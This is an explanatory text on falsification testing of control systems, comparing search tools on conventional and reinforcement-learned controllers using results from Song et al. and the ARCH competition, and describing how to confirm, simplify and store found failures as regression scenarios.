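In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether tools built for conventional controllers also work on learned ones. They collected nine simulated systems: cruise control, lane keeping, parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, engine fuel control, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each came with a conventional controller, and they trained 23 alternatives with reinforcement learning.

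The searches varied outside influences, such as the acceleration of the car ahead or the flow of steam, and tried to break each system's main safety requirement. Song and colleagues ran four search methods from two established tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo. Each method had 30 trials per controller, with a budget of 300 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials that found a violation for some of the controllers:

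| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wind turbine, conventional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
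| Chemical reactor, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method missed at least one failure that another method found. Someone who used only SOAR would have concluded that the PPO fuel controller was safe, although Nelder–Mead made it fail in every trial, after about seven simulations on average.

The results of Song and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that existing tools are not effective enough for learned controllers. Together, the methods they tested found failures in eight of the nine conventional controllers but only 11 of the 23 learned ones. The other 12 may have failures that the methods missed, or they may meet the requirement. For the chemical reactor, for example, learning may have produced better controllers. Some methods also missed failures that others found in conventional controllers, such as the one for the wind turbine, so missed failures are not specific to learned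 controllers.

The study also tested combinations of a conventional and a learned controller. For fuel control, Nelder–Mead found failures in 29 of 30 trials, and CMA-ES in all 30, when the system switched between the two controllers at random every second. No method found a failure when the system switched every tenth of a second or chose the controller according to the state of the plant. A combined controller therefore needs its own search, even if both controllers have been tested separately.

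### The ARCH competition

ARCH is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. For its falsification category, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools against purely random sampling. Each had ten trials per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

Two of the benchmarks have neural-network controllers. In one, the network has to hold a floating magnet close to a changing target position. The table gives the number of successful trials for one fixed input format, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets:

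| Requirement for the magnet | Random sampling | ForeSee (tree search) | ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimisation) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tolerance | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | 10 (158) |
| Looser tolerance | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |

All three tools needed fewer simulations than random sampling at the normal tolerance, but only GLLMPro was reliable at the looser one, where failures are rarer. With a less restricted input format, random sampling averaged 39 simulations at the normal tolerance, compared with 73 for ForeSee and 367 for ConBO-LS. The report lists no independent confirmation of those random runs. If the result holds up, an elaborate search can need more simulations than random sampling when many inputs cause a failure. Random sampling is easy to include as a baseline.

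No tool found a violation of the requirement for the other neural benchmark, a steam condenser. The condenser's input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, so there may be no violation to find. The two benchmarks do not suggest that learned controllers are always hard to falsify, but two are too few for a general conclusion.

Language models are a new kind of optimiser in these tests. GLLMPro gives GPT-5 the requirement, the signal names and the earlier results, and GPT-5 proposes new inputs. GLLMPro broke the car's speed requirement on the first simulation in all ten trials, while random sampling never broke it in 1,500 simulations. The signal names may have helped, since a model that sees the word "throttle" can guess that full throttle makes a car go fast. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling when the requirement was that the car should not leave fourth gear too soon after shifting into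 it, needing 161 simulations on average compared with 48.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a language-model tool whose prompt includes the plant's outputs and the moment when the margin was smallest. They report that it needed fewer simulations than existing tools on 14 of 21 requirements, and that it typically succeeded at the first attempt on six of those 14. However, the benchmark models and many failing inputs have been public for years. A language model's training data may include some of them, so new plants would be a better test.

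Rankings by the average number of simulations can also hide missed failures. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), FReaK needed very few simulations in the 2024 competition but could not find violations of two requirements for which another tool, DTFal, found them. Some tools also benefit from knowledge of the benchmark. The ATheNA team studied each model and wrote a separate search goal for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner and advise engineers to choose a tool that fits their needs.

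The organisers added five automatically generated models in 2025 to address a shortage of benchmarks (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). In 2026, random sampling produced no violations of the requirements for three of them.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure may have run too few simulations. ForeSee found violations of the car's speed requirement in eight of ten trials, but the median successful trial took 381 simulations. With the limit of 300 that Song and colleagues used, at most four trials would have succeeded. Anyone reporting a search result therefore has to include the simulation limit, the number of trials and the search method.

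More simulations don't help if the search cannot represent the disturbance that causes the failure. For example, the small plant with K = 14 has disturbances between −1 and 1 and a limit of 0.15. If the disturbance can change only every five time steps, the state never moves further than about 0.136, so even an unlimited search finds no failure. A disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1 at every time step moves the state to 0.165, which exceeds the limit.

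Part-X, another tool in the competition, estimates what share of the inputs could cause a failure, which is meant to make an unsuccessful search more informative. For the steam condenser, its 95% upper limit was 0.0027% in the fixed input format. That limit may be unreliable, because the same method gave an upper limit of zero for a requirement on second gear even though Part-X had found violations of it in all ten trials. Random sampling broke that requirement after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of the inputs cause a failure.

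Passes in independent random scenarios give a more dependable upper limit on the failure rate than a search that finds no failures, though only for the conditions sampled. A tester can check the search by running it on a controller with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

### Turning a found failure into a fixed scenario

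Before adding a failure to the suite, the tester has to confirm it with a replay, preferably using a separate program. The ARCH organisers do this with the inputs that teams submit. Some failures reported by one tool, FalCAuN, were not confirmed because the tool ignores some of what happens between its sampling points. In another case, a tool found failures with the throttle just below the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees. The results file rounded the angle to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected the input as out of range. The suite should therefore store disturbances at full precision.

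The next job is to simplify the disturbance, which makes the cause easier to see. The tester removes or weakens one part at a time, replays the run and keeps the change only if the controller still fails. For the small plant, the search found a disturbance of 3 for 15 time steps, followed by 2 for the remaining 35:

1. Setting the last 35 steps to zero leaves the largest error at 0.866, so they were not needed.
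2. Shortening the pulse to 14, 13 and 12 steps reduces the error to 0.851, 0.834 and 0.816, all still above the limit of 0.8.
3. With 11 steps, the error is 0.796 and the controller passes, so the tester goes back to 12.

The result is a pulse of 3 that lasts 12 time steps. Before storing it, the tester checks whether any controller can pass:

| Length of the pulse | K = 4 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|
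| 11 steps | 0.796 (pass) | 0.756 (pass) |
| 12 steps | 0.816 (fail) | 0.780 (pass) |
| 13 steps | 0.834 (fail) | 0.802 (fail) |
| Whole run | 0.997 (fail) | 0.996 (fail) |

The simplified scenario can be passed and distinguishes the two controllers, while both fail under the original disturbance. The 11-step version is also worth keeping as a regression test.

K = 14 passes the 12-step pulse, so a scenario that makes one controller fail may not make another fail. A suite filled with one controller's failures is suitable for checking whether a new version has fixed an old problem, but it makes comparisons unfair because it puts that controller at a disadvantage. A fairer method is to search against every controller with the same budget, pool the failures and run all the controllers on the whole pool.

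Besides the usual fields, the stored scenario should record which controller version failed, by what margin, and why the disturbance is considered plausible. Keeping the original disturbance lets someone repeat the simplification. The *Replication Package* for the study by Song and colleagues contains the plants, the trained controllers and the search scripts. It lists the number of simulations, the time and the margin for each trial, but its description does not mention the inputs that caused the failures. Anyone reusing those failures may have to search for them again.

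Stored failures can also be useful beyond the simulator that produced them. In *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014) searched for step changes in the target that upset a conventional controller for a car's air compressor. Each test consisted of two numbers, the targets before and after the step. The search found worse cases than the company's experts had devised. When the researchers ran these cases with the controller's real hardware, they also found differences between the simulated plant and the real one.

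After retraining a learned controller, the tester first replays the stored failures, which takes only a few runs, and then runs a new search for failures that the retraining introduced. The tester puts any new failures through the same checks before adding them to the suite.
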